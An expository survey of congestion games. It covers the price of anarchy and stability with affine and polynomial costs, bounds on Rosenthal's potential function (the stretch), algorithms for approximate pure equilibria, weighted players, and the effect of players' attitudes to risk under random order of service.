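# The price of anarchy in congestion games when players face uncertain costs: risk attitudes and bounds on the potential function

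## Congestion games, the potential function and the price of anarchy

A congestion game models players who share resources that get worse as more players use them. The standard example is drivers choosing roads, but the players can also be computing jobs competing for servers. Each player chooses the option with the lowest cost to itself, given what the others are doing, and ignores the delay this causes everyone else. The outcome can be stable and still be worse for the group than one a central authority could impose, and the price of anarchy measures how much worse.

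The classical theory assumes that players know what each choice will cost. Real drivers do not know how long a road will take today, and two drivers with the same information may choose differently because one dislikes risk more. Since about 2010, researchers have worked out how such uncertainty changes the price of anarchy. Separate research examines how large the potential function can be in a stable outcome. This function is a single number that falls whenever a player makes a change that benefits them. The two lines of research share much of their mathematics, and both build on the results for known costs.

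### The model

A congestion game has n players and a finite set E of resources. Each player has a list of allowed strategies, and each strategy is a set of resources. In a road network the resources are stretches of road and a strategy is a route from the player's origin to the player's destination. The load on a resource e, written x_e, is the number of players who use it. Each of them pays c_e(x_e), where c_e is the cost function of that resource. If s = (s_1, ..., s_n) lists everyone's strategies, player i pays in total

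C_i(s) = Σ c_e(x_e), summed over the resources e in s_i.

Costs are non-negative and do not fall as the load rises. Most of the exact results concern affine costs, c_e(x) = a_e·x + b_e with a_e, b_e ≥ 0, which many papers call linear.

The social cost C(s) is the sum of all players' costs. Since x_e players each incur a cost of c_e(x_e) on resource e, it also equals Σ x_e·c_e(x_e) over all resources. A planner could instead measure social cost by the worst-off player's cost, but with affine costs the ratio between equilibrium and optimum can then grow like the square root of the number of players, as Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005) showed in *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games*.

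An outcome is a Nash equilibrium if no player can lower their own cost by changing strategy alone. The equilibrium is pure if no player randomises between strategies. A game may have several equilibria with very different social costs, so the comparison with the optimum depends on which equilibrium is used. In *Worst-case equilibria*, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) proposed dividing the social cost of the worst equilibrium by the lowest social cost of any outcome. This ratio is called the price of anarchy. For a class of games, such as all those with affine costs, it is the largest such ratio among games in the class.

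The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, motivated it with the example of a network protocol designer. The designer cannot force users to comply, but can propose an outcome that no user has a reason to leave, and would naturally propose the cheapest such outcome.

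### Rosenthal's potential

Robert Rosenthal introduced congestion games in 1973 and proved that each of them has a pure equilibrium. The proof uses the function

Φ(s) = Σ [c_e(1) + c_e(2) + ... + c_e(x_e)], summed over all resources e.

Φ is the total cost the players would incur if they joined each resource one at a time and each incurred the cost at the moment of joining. In the game, everyone on a resource incurs the cost at the final load, so Φ is not the players' actual total cost.

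Suppose that player i switches from one strategy to another while everyone else stays put. Resources that belong to both strategies, or to neither, keep their load and contribute the same amount as before. On a resource that player i leaves, the load drops from x_e to x_e − 1, so the bracket loses its last term, c_e(x_e). That is exactly what player i was paying there. On a resource that player i joins, the bracket gains the term c_e(x_e + 1), which is exactly what player i now pays there. Adding up,

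Φ(after) − Φ(before) = C_i(after) − C_i(before).

The switch also changes the costs of other players, sometimes by a lot, but none of that enters Φ.

The game has finitely many outcomes, so at least one has the lowest potential Φ. That outcome is an equilibrium, because any move that benefited a player would lower Φ further. For the same reason, if players keep making improving moves one at a time, in any order, they must eventually stop at an equilibrium.

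Players may take a very long time to reach a pure equilibrium. Anshelevich and colleagues constructed a network game in which a sequence of best responses runs for a number of steps exponential in the number of players. The guarantee that a pure equilibrium exists also depends on players being of equal size. Gairing's tutorial *Quantifying the Efficiency of Congestion Games* (2014) gives a two-player network game with no pure equilibrium, in which one player sends twice as much traffic as the other. With affine costs, a pure equilibrium exists for players of any size because a modified potential still works.

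### Three players and a ratio of 5/2

How bad can an equilibrium be when costs are affine? Christodoulou and Koutsoupias gave an example small enough to check by hand. There are three players and six resources, g_1, g_2, g_3 and h_1, h_2, h_3, and the cost of each resource equals its load. Player i has two strategies:

- a short one, {g_i, h_i};
- a long one, {g_(i+1), h_(i−1), h_(i+1)}, where the numbering wraps around, so that 3 + 1 means 1 and 1 − 1 means 3.

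If everyone plays short, no two players share a resource, so each player's cost is 1 + 1 = 2 and the social cost is 6. No outcome has a lower social cost, because every strategy contains at least two resources and each resource adds at least 1 to its user's cost.

If every player plays long, each g resource has one user and each h resource has two, so each player's cost is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. Suppose player 1 switches to {g_1, h_1}. Player 3 is already on g_1, so the load there becomes 2. Players 2 and 3 are both on h_1, so the load there becomes 3. Player 1's cost is then 2 + 3 = 5, the same as before. By symmetry, the other two players don't gain by switching either, so this is an equilibrium. Its social cost is 15 and the optimum is 6, a ratio of 5/2.

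Potential and social cost in the game depend only on how many players play long:

| Players on the long strategy | Potential Φ | Social cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 10 | 13 |
| 2 | 12 | 16 |
| 3 | 12 | 15 |

The top row is also an equilibrium, since a player who left it would raise their cost from 2 to 6. The game's best equilibrium is therefore optimal, and only its worst is inefficient.

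The bottom two rows have equal potential, which is the tie that player 1 faced. In the game as stated, the bad equilibrium survives only because of that tie, since a single player who switched for no reason would set off a series of moves back to the optimum. The tie disappears if each h resource costs 0.99 times its load. A player in the bad equilibrium then pays 4.96 and would pay 4.97 after switching, so everyone strictly prefers to stay. The optimum costs 1.99 per player, and the ratio is still 2.49.

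The same construction works for three or more players. With two players, the ratio cannot exceed 2. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias found that when all players have the same set of strategies, the worst ratio for N players is (5N − 2)/(2N + 1), which is about 1.86 for three players and approaches 5/2 as N grows.

### Why affine costs cannot do worse

No congestion game with affine costs has a price of anarchy above 5/2. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias proved this in 2005, and Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein (2005), in *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow*, proved it independently at the same conference. The argument rests on an inequality about whole numbers: for all non-negative integers x and y,

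y(x + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)x².

Multiplying the claimed inequality by 3 and moving everything to one side gives x² − 3xy + 5y² − 3y ≥ 0. For y = 0, the left side is x². For y = 1, it is (x − 1)(x − 2), which is negative only when x is strictly between 1 and 2, and so never for an integer x. For y ≥ 2, it is a quadratic in x with negative discriminant 12y − 11y², so it is always positive.

Let s be an equilibrium with loads x_e, and let s* be an optimal outcome with loads y_e. Player i could switch to s*_i, the strategy that i plays in the optimum, and does not gain by doing so. After the switch the load on any resource in s*_i is at most x_e + 1. Hence

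C_i(s) ≤ Σ [a_e(x_e + 1) + b_e], summed over the resources e in s*_i.

Add this up over all players. Resource e appears once for each player who uses it in the optimum, which is y_e times, so

C(s) ≤ Σ y_e[a_e(x_e + 1) + b_e] ≤ (5/3)C(s*) + (1/3)C(s).

The last step applies the whole-number inequality to each resource. The terms with b_e also satisfy the bound because b_e·y_e is at most (5/3)b_e·y_e. Subtracting (1/3)C(s) from both sides gives (2/3)C(s) ≤ (5/3)C(s*), so C(s) ≤ (5/2)C(s*).

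In the three-player game, every inequality in the proof holds with equality. Apart from x = y = 0, the whole-number inequality is an equality only at x = 1, y = 1 and at x = 2, y = 1, which are the loads on the g resources and the h resources respectively.

Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, observed that many proofs in the field have this shape, and gave the shape a name. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every two outcomes s and s*,

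Σ C_i(s*_i, s_−i) ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s), summed over all players i,

where (s*_i, s_−i) is the outcome in which player i plays s*_i and the others play as in s. If λ > 0 and μ < 1, the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ). The proof is the one just given: the social cost is the sum of the players' costs, no player gains by switching to s*_i, and smoothness bounds the total cost of those switches. Affine congestion games are (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, which gives (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2. In a congestion game it is enough to check the condition on one resource at a time, in the form y·c(x + 1) ≤ λ·y·c(y) + μ·x·c(x).

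What makes the definition useful is that it has to hold for every outcome s, whether or not s is an equilibrium. The proof uses the equilibrium condition only once for each player, to compare s_i with s*_i. The comparison survives when s is random and all costs are averages. The same bound of 5/2 therefore covers:

- mixed equilibria, where each player randomises independently;
- correlated equilibria, where a mediator draws an outcome at random and privately recommends a strategy to each player, and no player gains by disobeying;
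- coarse correlated equilibria, where no player gains by committing to a fixed strategy before hearing the recommendation;
- repeated play without regret, where each player's average cost over time comes close to that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Here the bound applies to the average social cost over the rounds, plus an error that vanishes as the rounds go on.

The argument also covers approximate equilibria. If no player can cut their cost by more than a factor q, the bound becomes qλ/(1 − qμ). For affine costs and the values of λ and μ above, this is 5q/(3 − q) for q < 3, or about 2.9 at q = 1.1. Other values of λ and μ can give better bounds when q is larger.

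Roughgarden proved that, for congestion games with any given set of allowed cost functions, the best bound that smoothness can deliver equals the true worst case for pure equilibria. This holds for the class as a whole, but special cases can have a lower price of anarchy. If each player picks exactly one resource, all players have the same choices and costs are affine, the price of anarchy for pure equilibria is 4/3. No smoothness argument can prove that figure, because smoothness bounds also apply to mixed equilibria, which can be worse in these games. Kashaev (2025), in *Price of Anarchy for Congestion and Scheduling Games via Vector Fitting*, uses a different technique, deriving several known bounds from the dual of a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation problem.

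The price of anarchy is 5/2 when costs are affine and players are equal in size. Awerbuch and colleagues showed that it rises to (3 + √5)/2, about 2.618, when players may differ in size. For polynomial costs with non-negative coefficients, the price of anarchy grows faster than exponentially in the degree. The exact formula in Gairing's tutorial gives 115/12, or about 9.6, for degree two.

### Negligible players and Pigou's two roads

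In heavy traffic, one car adds little to congestion. Nonatomic games idealize this by replacing the finite set of players with a continuum, in which each player has a negligible effect on costs. Atomic games have finitely many players, each with a non-negligible effect.

The standard nonatomic example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. Two roads lead from the same origin to the same destination. In Gairing's version there are 100 cars. One road takes x minutes when x cars use it, and the other always takes 100 minutes. The congestible road is never slower than the constant one, so in equilibrium all the cars take it and each needs 100 minutes, for a total of 10,000 minutes. If half the cars take each road, 50 still need 100 minutes but the other 50 need only 50 minutes. The total falls to 7,500 minutes, which is the minimum, so the ratio of the equilibrium total to the minimum is 4/3.

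Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that no network with affine costs and negligible players does worse than this, however large or tangled it is. A short proof follows the atomic one with a single change. A negligible player who joins a resource does not raise its load, so c(x) takes the place of c(x + 1), and the loads no longer need to be whole numbers. The inequality xy ≤ y² + x²/4 holds for all real x and y, because the difference between the two sides is (y − x/2)². It gives

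y(ax + b) ≤ y(ay + b) + (1/4)x(ax + b),

which is smoothness with λ = 1 and μ = 1/4, and so a bound of 1/(1 − 1/4) = 4/3.

The gap between 4/3 and 5/2 thus comes entirely from the extra unit of load that a deviating player adds. This unit matters when the loads on individual resources are small, as in the three-player game, where they are 1 and 2. Having many players does not by itself lower the ratio, since many separate copies of the three-player game still have a ratio of 5/2. Nonatomic games are also simpler because all their equilibria have essentially the same cost, so the price of stability equals the price of anarchy.

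### The best equilibrium

The distinction between best and worst equilibria matters more in atomic games. Anshelevich and colleagues started from an example in which each link of a network has a fixed price that its users split equally, so sharing lowers costs. Suppose k users each choose between a link of price 1 and a link of price k. If everyone is on the expensive link, each pays 1, and a user who moved alone to the cheap link would also pay 1, so this is an equilibrium. It costs k times the optimum. A proof using the potential function shows that the best equilibrium in such networks never costs more than 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k times the optimum, a sum that grows only logarithmically in k.

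With affine costs that rise with use, the same approach needs two facts about how the potential compares with the social cost:

Φ(s) ≤ C(s) ≤ 2Φ(s) for every outcome s.

The left inequality holds for any costs that do not fall with load. On each resource Φ adds c_e(1), c_e(2) and so on up to c_e(x_e), which makes x_e terms, none larger than the last. The social cost counts the last term x_e times. For the right inequality, add up the affine costs:

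c_e(1) + ... + c_e(x_e) = a_e·x_e(x_e + 1)/2 + b_e·x_e.

Resource e's term in Φ is at least half of its contribution to the social cost, a_e·x_e² + b_e·x_e. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005), in *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria*, use the exact relation, in which Φ equals half the social cost plus half of Σ (a_e + b_e)x_e. In the bad equilibrium of the three-player game, Φ is 7.5 + 4.5 = 12.

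Now start from an optimal outcome s* and let players make improving moves until they stop at an equilibrium s. The potential has not risen, so

C(s) ≤ 2Φ(s) ≤ 2Φ(s*) ≤ 2C(s*).

The price of stability is therefore at most 2. The same bound applies to any equilibrium the players reach from the optimum, so nobody has to search for the best one. For polynomial costs of degree d with non-negative coefficients, the factor 2 becomes d + 1.

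The bound of 2 is higher than the exact value. The chain above uses the equilibrium condition only through the potential. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias combined it with the inequality that no player gains by switching to their strategy in the optimum, which lowered the bound to 1.6. They also constructed games whose only equilibrium has a cost nearly 1 + √3/3 (about 1.577) times the optimum, and later work showed that this is the exact value.

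The chain does not apply to equilibria with a higher potential than the optimum, which can exist. In the three-player game, the bad equilibrium has potential 12, while the minimum is 6. The stretch of a class of games is the largest ratio of an equilibrium's potential to the minimum potential in the same game. Researchers began to bound the stretch itself some years later.

### When players and planner count different costs

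So far, C_i(s) has been both the cost that player i tries to minimize and the cost that the planner adds up across players. The smoothness proof relies on this in its first step, where the social cost is the sum of the costs that players compare when deciding whether to change strategy.

When costs are uncertain, the cost that players act on can differ from the cost that the planner counts. For example, if a server handles waiting jobs in random order, the owner of a job may plan for the worst and assume that it will come last, while the server's operator adds up the waits that actually occur. Kleer and Schäfer (2017), in *Tight Inefficiency Bounds for Perception-Parameterized Affine Congestion Games*, therefore define one cost for the players' decisions and another for the planner's total. An equilibrium is an outcome in which no player can lower their own perceived cost, and the price of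 anarchy compares outcomes by the planner's cost.

The separation can lower or raise the total travel time. Suppose that drivers on Pigou's roads, to be safe, count every minute on the congestible road as two. They spread out until 2x = 100, which puts 50 cars on each road, and the real total falls from 10,000 minutes to the optimal 7,500. Now suppose that the constant road takes 200 minutes instead of 100. Drivers who judge times correctly all take the congestible road, for a total of 10,000 minutes, which is optimal. If they count each minute on the congestible road as four, half of them take the constant road and the total rises to 12,500.

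## How large the potential can be at equilibrium: the stretch, 2011 to 2014

The stretch of a class of games is the largest ratio Φ(s)/Φ(s*) in any game of the class, where s is an equilibrium and s* minimizes the potential. The q-stretch is defined the same way, but s can be any q-approximate equilibrium, in which no player can cut their cost by more than a factor q by changing strategy alone.

The stretch is defined like the price of anarchy, but with the potential in place of the social cost. Although no player bears the potential as a cost, bounding it became useful in computer science because the stretch turned out to determine how good an equilibrium a fast algorithm could find.

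### Equilibria that are hard to find

Rosenthal's existence proof gives no fast way of finding a pure equilibrium. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved in 2004 that the problem is PLS-complete. PLS is a class of problems in which the goal is to find a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. A PLS-complete problem is as hard as any other in the class, and nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for one. Later work extended the result to affine costs. If a computer cannot find an equilibrium in reasonable time, drivers probably won't find one by trial and error.

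Players who ignore small gains do not, in general, settle down sooner. In *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* (2008), Skopalik and Vöcking proved that finding a q-approximate equilibrium is also PLS-complete, for any factor q that a computer can calculate efficiently. They also built games in which every sequence of sufficiently large improvements from a certain starting point is exponentially long. The known positive results covered special cases. For example, Chien and Sinclair had shown that players reach an approximate equilibrium quickly if they all choose from the same strategies and no cost jumps too sharply when one more user arrives.

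*Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues, 2018; first presented in 2011) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for finding approximate equilibria when players have different sets of strategies. With affine costs, it finds a (2 + ε)-approximate equilibrium for any small ε > 0, where the 2 is the stretch.

### The block algorithm

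The algorithm tells players when to move, and each move is an ordinary best response. It runs as follows for n players with affine costs:

1. For each player, work out the lowest cost the player could have if nobody else were in the game. Start the player on the strategy that achieves it.
2. Sort the players into blocks by this cost, with the most expensive players in block 1. The upper limit of each block is 4n^(2ψ+2) times that of the next, where ψ > 0 is a constant that sets the accuracy.
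3. Let the players in blocks 1 and 2 move, one at a time. A player in block 1 moves only to cut their cost by more than a factor p, which is slightly above 2. A player in block 2 moves whenever they can cut their cost by more than a factor q = 1 + n^(−ψ), which is barely above 1.
4. When no such move remains, freeze block 1 for good. Then treat blocks 2 and 3 in the same way, with factor p for block 2 and factor q for block 3, and continue down the list.

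The blocks limit the number of moves because, within a phase, the costs of all players who may move differ by at most a polynomial factor. Each move lowers the potential by a reasonable fraction of the mover's cost, so the potential can fall only polynomially many times. The bound is of order n^(5ψ+6), or n^11 for ψ = 1, which for large n is only of theoretical interest.

When block 1 is frozen, no player in it can cut their cost by more than a factor p. Later moves could change this by increasing congestion on the resources a frozen player uses or reducing it on those the player didn't choose. Caragiannis and colleagues used the stretch to show that neither effect is large.

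Let P be the potential of the block 2 players who move in phase 2, measured at the start of that phase with everyone else held fixed. Phase 1 left these players in a q-approximate equilibrium, so P is at most the q-stretch times the lowest potential they could reach.

Now let P′ be their potential at the end of phase 2. A player whose last move brought their cost down to c had been paying more than pc, so that move lowered the potential by more than (p − 1)c. These final costs c add up to at least P′. To see this, rank the users of a resource by the time of their last move. The k-th of them found at least k − 1 others already settled there, and so paid at least the cost at load k, which is the k-th term of the resource's potential. Putting the two facts together,

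P − P′ ≥ (p − 1)P′, and hence P′ ≤ P/p.

But p is larger than the q-stretch, so P′ would be lower than the lowest potential these players could reach, which is impossible. This sketch ignores the moves of the players in block 3, whose costs are much lower, and the contradiction disappears only if P is so small that those moves matter. The players who move in phase 2 therefore have very little potential between them, far less than the cost of any player in block 1, so they cannot change a frozen player's costs by much. At the end, no player can cut their cost by more than a factor of p(1 + 4/n^ψ).

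The argument applies the stretch bound to a subset of the players while the others keep their strategies fixed. This works because the subset plays a congestion game of its own. If t of the other players use a resource with cost ax + b, the subset faces the cost ax + (at + b), which is again affine with non-negative coefficients. The sign condition matters because Caragiannis and colleagues proved that if b may be negative, finding an approximate equilibrium is PLS-complete for any efficiently computable factor, even when no player's cost is ever negative.

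### Why the stretch is 2 for affine costs

Let s be an equilibrium with loads x_e and let s* now be an outcome of minimum potential, with loads y_e. As in the proof of the 5/2 bound, no player gains by switching to their strategy in s*. Adding up over all players gives

Σ { a_e[y_e(x_e + 1) − x_e²] + b_e(y_e − x_e) } ≥ 0, summed over all resources e.

Call the left side the slack. It is non-negative, so adding it to Φ(s) cannot make the total smaller. It is then enough to show that Φ(s) plus the slack is at most 2Φ(s*), which can be checked on one resource at a time. For the terms with a_e, the claim is that

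y(y + 1) − x(x + 1)/2 − [y(x + 1) − x²] ≥ 0.

The left side equals (y − x/2)² + x(x − 2)/4. Both parts are non-negative if x = 0 or x ≥ 2. For x = 1 the sum is y(y − 1), which is never negative for a whole number y. The terms with b_e leave 2y − x − (y − x) = y, which is also non-negative. Therefore Φ(s) ≤ 2Φ(s*).

Caragiannis and colleagues said they had examples where the bound of 2 is tight, but printed none. The bound is tight in the three-player game from the 5/2 bound, where the potential is 12 at the bad equilibrium and 6 at its minimum. The loads (x, y) are (1, 1) on the g resources and (2, 1) on the h resources, and the inequality holds with equality at both pairs. If each h resource costs 0.99 times its load, which removes the tie as before, the ratio is still 1.99.

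The algorithm works with q slightly above 1, so it needs the q-stretch. In a q-approximate equilibrium the slack can be negative, but each player's possible gain is at most a share 1 − 1/q of their cost. The slack is therefore at least −(1 − 1/q)C(s), and since C(s) ≤ 2Φ(s) for affine costs,

Φ(s) − 2(1 − 1/q)Φ(s) ≤ 2Φ(s*).

This rearranges to Φ(s) ≤ [2q/(2 − q)]·Φ(s*) for q < 2, which is the bound Caragiannis and colleagues proved. At q = 1.1, the factor is about 2.44.

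The formula's bound of 2.44 at q = 1.1 is slightly too high. If each h resource in the three-player game has cost 12/7 times its load, a player in the bad outcome has cost 55/7, which switching would reduce to 50/7, so the outcome is exactly a 1.1-approximate equilibrium. Its potential is 43/19 (about 2.26) times the minimum, and no affine game does worse at q = 1.1. This follows from multiplying the summed condition, q·Σ y_e[a_e(x_e + 1) + b_e] − C(s) ≥ 0, by 20/19, adding it to Φ(s), and checking whole numbers as before. The difference between 2.26 and 2.44 does not affect the algorithm's guarantee, because there q tends to 1 as the number of players grows.

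### From affine costs to general ones

For polynomial costs of degree d, Caragiannis and colleagues took a shortcut through the price of anarchy. The social cost lies between Φ and (d + 1)Φ, so if s is an approximate equilibrium and R is the price of anarchy for such equilibria, then

Φ(s) ≤ C(s) ≤ R·C(s*) ≤ (d + 1)R·Φ(s*).

In *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games* (2008), Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis had studied how the price of anarchy worsens for approximate equilibria, and this line of work gave an R of order d^O(d). The extra factor d + 1 does not change that order, so the algorithm finds d^O(d)-approximate equilibria. Caragiannis and colleagues called the bound "rather rough". For affine costs and exact equilibria, the same shortcut would give a bound of 2 × 5/2 = 5 instead of 2.

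Feldotto, Gairing and Skopalik (2014), in *Bounding the Potential Function in Congestion Games and Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria*, bounded the potential directly. Their inequality holds for any two outcomes s and s*, whether or not s is an equilibrium:

Φ(s) ≤ Ψ·Φ(s*) + Σ [C_i(s) − C_i(s*_i, s_−i)], summed over all players i.

The last sum is the total that the players could save if each of them, alone, switched to their strategy in s*. The factor Ψ depends only on which cost functions the class allows. It is the largest value, over all allowed cost functions c and all whole-number loads x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1, of

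[y·c(x + 1) − x·c(x) + c(1) + ... + c(x)] / [c(1) + ... + c(y)].

The original proof split the difference between the two outcomes into paths and cycles. Feldotto (2018), in *Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Congestion, Opinion Formation and Facility Location Games*, replaced it with a short argument that extends the affine proof above. On a resource with loads x and y, the players who switch to it would have a total cost of at most y·c(x + 1), and its present users have a total cost of x·c(x). The difference between these amounts is the resource's share of the slack, and the definition of Ψ gives the exact limit on a resource's potential plus slack.

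In an equilibrium no player can save by switching, so the last sum is zero or negative and the stretch is at most Ψ. The inequality also gives a lower bound on the unknown minimum of the potential from any outcome, even one that is not an equilibrium. In the three-player game, suppose one player plays long and the other two play short. The potential is 10, the long player could save 4 by switching, and the others could save nothing, so the minimum is at least (10 − 4)/2 = 3. The bad equilibrium gives a better bound, 12/2 = 6, which is the true minimum.

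For polynomials with non-negative coefficients, the ratio is largest at y = 1. With quadratic costs, the worst load is x = 2, which gives 9 − 8 + 5 = 6. The table compares the resulting values with those the shortcut would give for exact equilibria.

| Degree | Price of anarchy | Stretch bound from the price of anarchy | Direct bound Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 28.75 | 6 |
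| 3 | 41.5 | 166 | 20 |
| 4 | 267.6 | 1,338 | 111 |
| 5 | 1,514 | 9,081 | 571 |

The second column follows from the exact formula in Gairing's tutorial. *Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi, 2020) lists the same values except for degree five, where its 1,414 appears to be a misprint. The paper also shows how to reduce the algorithm's factors by changing the costs that players respond to while the algorithm runs.

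A small game shows that the values in the last column are exact. There are k + 1 players and k + 1 shared resources, each with cost x^d. Player i can use either only shared resource i, or all the other shared resources plus a private one with constant cost (k + 1)^d − k^(d+1). If everyone chooses the second option, each shared resource has k users, and each player's total cost is k·k^d plus the private cost, or (k + 1)^d. If player i switched to shared resource i, they would be its (k + 1)-th user and have the same cost, so this is an equilibrium.

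With d = 2 and k = 2, the private resource costs 1 and the equilibrium's potential is 3(1 + 4) + 3 = 18. The minimum potential is 3, so the ratio is 6. For degrees 1, 3, 4 and 5, setting k to 1, 2, 3 and 3 gives ratios of 2, 20, 111 and 571. Feldotto's larger construction for general cost functions matches the upper bound whenever the worst case in the definition of Ψ satisfies y·c(x + 1) ≥ x·c(x). Some classes of functions violate this condition and lack a matching example.

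These large factors depend on costs that start close to zero. A real road takes time to travel even when it is empty, and such a fixed cost sharply lowers the stretch. Feldotto computed a stretch of 1.5 for the cost x + 1 and 1.17 for x + 5. The stretch is 1.42 for (x + 5)², compared with 6 for x², and 3.49 for (x + 5)^5, compared with 571 for x^5. In a traffic model, the size of the fixed cost can therefore matter more than the degree of the polynomial.

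Feldotto and colleagues used Ψ in the block algorithm to obtain approximate equilibria with a factor of (1 + ε)Ψ, the first guarantee for general non-decreasing costs. The running time grows with the largest ratio between a resource's cost at load n and its cost at load 1. The bound on the number of moves is exponential when that ratio is, so the guarantee does not contradict the hardness result of Skopalik and Vöcking.

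The stretch also depends on the structure of the strategies. *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* (Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues, 2025) shows that if every player picks a single resource from the same list, all equilibria have the same potential, so the stretch is 1. It also gives the best factors within which a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimum potential in general, when the outcome need not be an equilibrium. For polynomial costs of degree 1 to 5, these factors are 1.5, 2.84, 6.75, 19.54 and 65.92, unless P = NP. Improving moves from such an outcome lead to an equilibrium with no higher potential, though this may take exponentially many moves.

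### Players of different sizes

So far each player has added one unit of load. In a weighted game, a player of weight w adds w units. Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues (2018), in *Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*, extended the algorithm to this case and defined the q-stretch for any game with a positive potential function. A player's cost is now their weight times the total cost of the resources they use. In the modified potential for affine costs, a resource with total weight L contributes

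a(L² + Σ w²)/2 + bL,

where the inner sum runs over its users. When all weights are 1, this is Rosenthal's potential.

The q-stretch of weighted affine games is at most (3 + √5)/2 + 6(q − 1) for q between 1 and 1.1. This bound rises from about 2.618 at q = 1 to about 3.218 at q = 1.1. The value at q = 1 is also the price of anarchy of these games. When the players all have equal weight, the stretch is 2, which is lower than the price of anarchy of 5/2.

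The two coincide because unequal weights allow bad equilibria in which nearly every resource has a single user, and when b = 0 a lone user of weight w contributes aw² to both the potential and the social cost. Take a long chain in which each player weighs 0.618 times as much as the one before, and resource i costs 2.618^i times its load. Player i can use resource i or resource i + 1, except that player 0 can use only resource 1. It is an equilibrium for every player i to use resource i + 1, because a player who switched to resource i would join the heavier player i − 1 and face the same cost as before. Each player then contributes 2.618 to the potential. If every player i after player 0 uses resource i instead, each contributes 1, apart from a fixed excess at the head of the chain. As the chain grows, the ratio of the first total to the second approaches 2.618.

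The algorithm has to change when players have weights, because one heavy player can multiply a light player's cost many times over. The cost a player would have alone therefore no longer indicates their cost when others are present, so the weighted version regroups the players in each phase by their current costs. With affine costs, it finds equilibria with an approximation factor as close to (3 + √5)/2 as desired.

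With quadratic or higher costs, a weighted game may have no pure equilibrium and no potential function. Caragiannis and colleagues therefore replaced the game with a similar one that has a potential. For two players of weights v and w on a resource with cost x², the true cost is v² + w² + 2vw, and the substitute is 2(v² + w² + vw). For polynomials of degree d, the substitute is between 1 and d! times the true cost. An equilibrium of the modified game is therefore a d!-approximate equilibrium of the original, which also proves that such approximate equilibria exist. The stretch of the modified game is at most 2^d·(d + 1)^(d+1) at q = 1, or 108 for quadratic costs. Multiplying by 2! gives a final guarantee of about 216.

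Feldotto, Gairing and colleagues (2017), in *Computing Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Shapley Value Weighted Congestion Games*, changed how users divide a resource's total cost. Under the Shapley value, each user's share is the average increase in total cost that their arrival causes when users join the resource in a random order. Games with these shares always have a potential. With affine costs or equal weights, the shares are the same as in the ordinary game. Otherwise, moving back from Shapley shares to ordinary costs loses a factor of only (d + 1)(d + 3)/8. For degree five, this factor is 6, while d! is 120. Calculating a share exactly is hard when a resource has many users, so the algorithm estimates it by sampling random orders.

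The resulting guarantee grows like (d/ln 2)^d times a polynomial in d, much more slowly than the earlier d^(2d+o(d)). The improvement appears only at higher degrees. For quadratic costs, the formulas give roughly 600 for the Shapley method and 216 for the older one, but at degree five they give about 64 million and 179 million. Both degree-five figures are too large to reassure a network operator. The Shapley bound on the stretch again relies on the price of anarchy, which makes it looser. Feldotto and colleagues note that known lower bounds on the price of anarchy also limit how small the stretch can be, so a much better guarantee would need a new kind of algorithm.

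### What a stretch bound says about social cost

For equal players with affine costs, the social cost lies between Φ and 2Φ, so a stretch of 2 gives a bound on the price of anarchy. If s is an equilibrium, s* minimizes the potential and o minimizes the social cost, then

C(s) ≤ 2Φ(s) ≤ 4Φ(s*) ≤ 4Φ(o) ≤ 4C(o).

The result is 4, although the true price of anarchy is 5/2. For quadratic costs the same steps give 3 × 6 = 18 instead of 9.58, and for degree five they give 3,426 instead of 1,514.

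In the three-player game, all of the loss comes from the first step, where the bad equilibrium has social cost 15 but twice its potential is 24. The other steps are exact because the same outcome minimizes both the potential and the social cost, and both minima are 6.

The bound of 4 multiplies two worst cases that cannot occur together. The first step is nearly exact only when loads are large. On a resource whose cost is proportional to its load x, the social cost is 2x/(x + 1) times the potential, which is 1 at load 1, 4/3 at load 2 and close to 2 at load 100. But the stretch reaches 2 only with loads of 1 and 2. In a nonatomic game, where integrals replace the sums in Φ, every equilibrium minimizes the potential, so the stretch is 1.

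The block algorithm finds equilibria that are close to 2-approximate. With affine costs, the results of Christodoulou and colleagues imply that the social cost of such an equilibrium is at most about 7.33 times the optimum. A bound derived from the potential would be useless here, because 2q/(2 − q) grows without limit as q approaches 2.

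## Random order of service and players' attitudes to risk, from 2013

In the games described so far, everyone who uses a resource pays the same cost. Bilò and Vinci (2023) point out in *Congestion games with priority-based scheduling* that this model suits a server that works on all its jobs in turn, a little at a time, so that they finish almost together. Many servers instead finish one job before starting the next. The owner of the first job waits much less than the owner of the last, and someone who must choose a server before the queue forms doesn't know how long the wait will be.

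*Risk sensitivity of price of anarchy under uncertainty* (Piliouras, Nikolova and Shamma, 2013) studies how the price of anarchy in a congestion game with this uncertainty changes with the players' attitude to risk. With affine costs, the price of anarchy is 5/3 if players minimize their expected cost and 2 if they plan for the worst case, compared with 5/2 in the ordinary game. Under some other attitudes it is unbounded. The journal version (2016) concludes that attitudes to uncertainty critically affect how well such a system performs.

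### Earlier models of random service

The 1999 paper that introduced the price of anarchy already considered links that carry out their tasks in random order. In *Random Order Congestion Games* (2009), Penn, Polukarov and Tennenholtz studied random service in a game where each player has one task that any of several machines can do. A player may send copies of the task to several machines, paying a fee t for each, and waits only until the first copy is finished.

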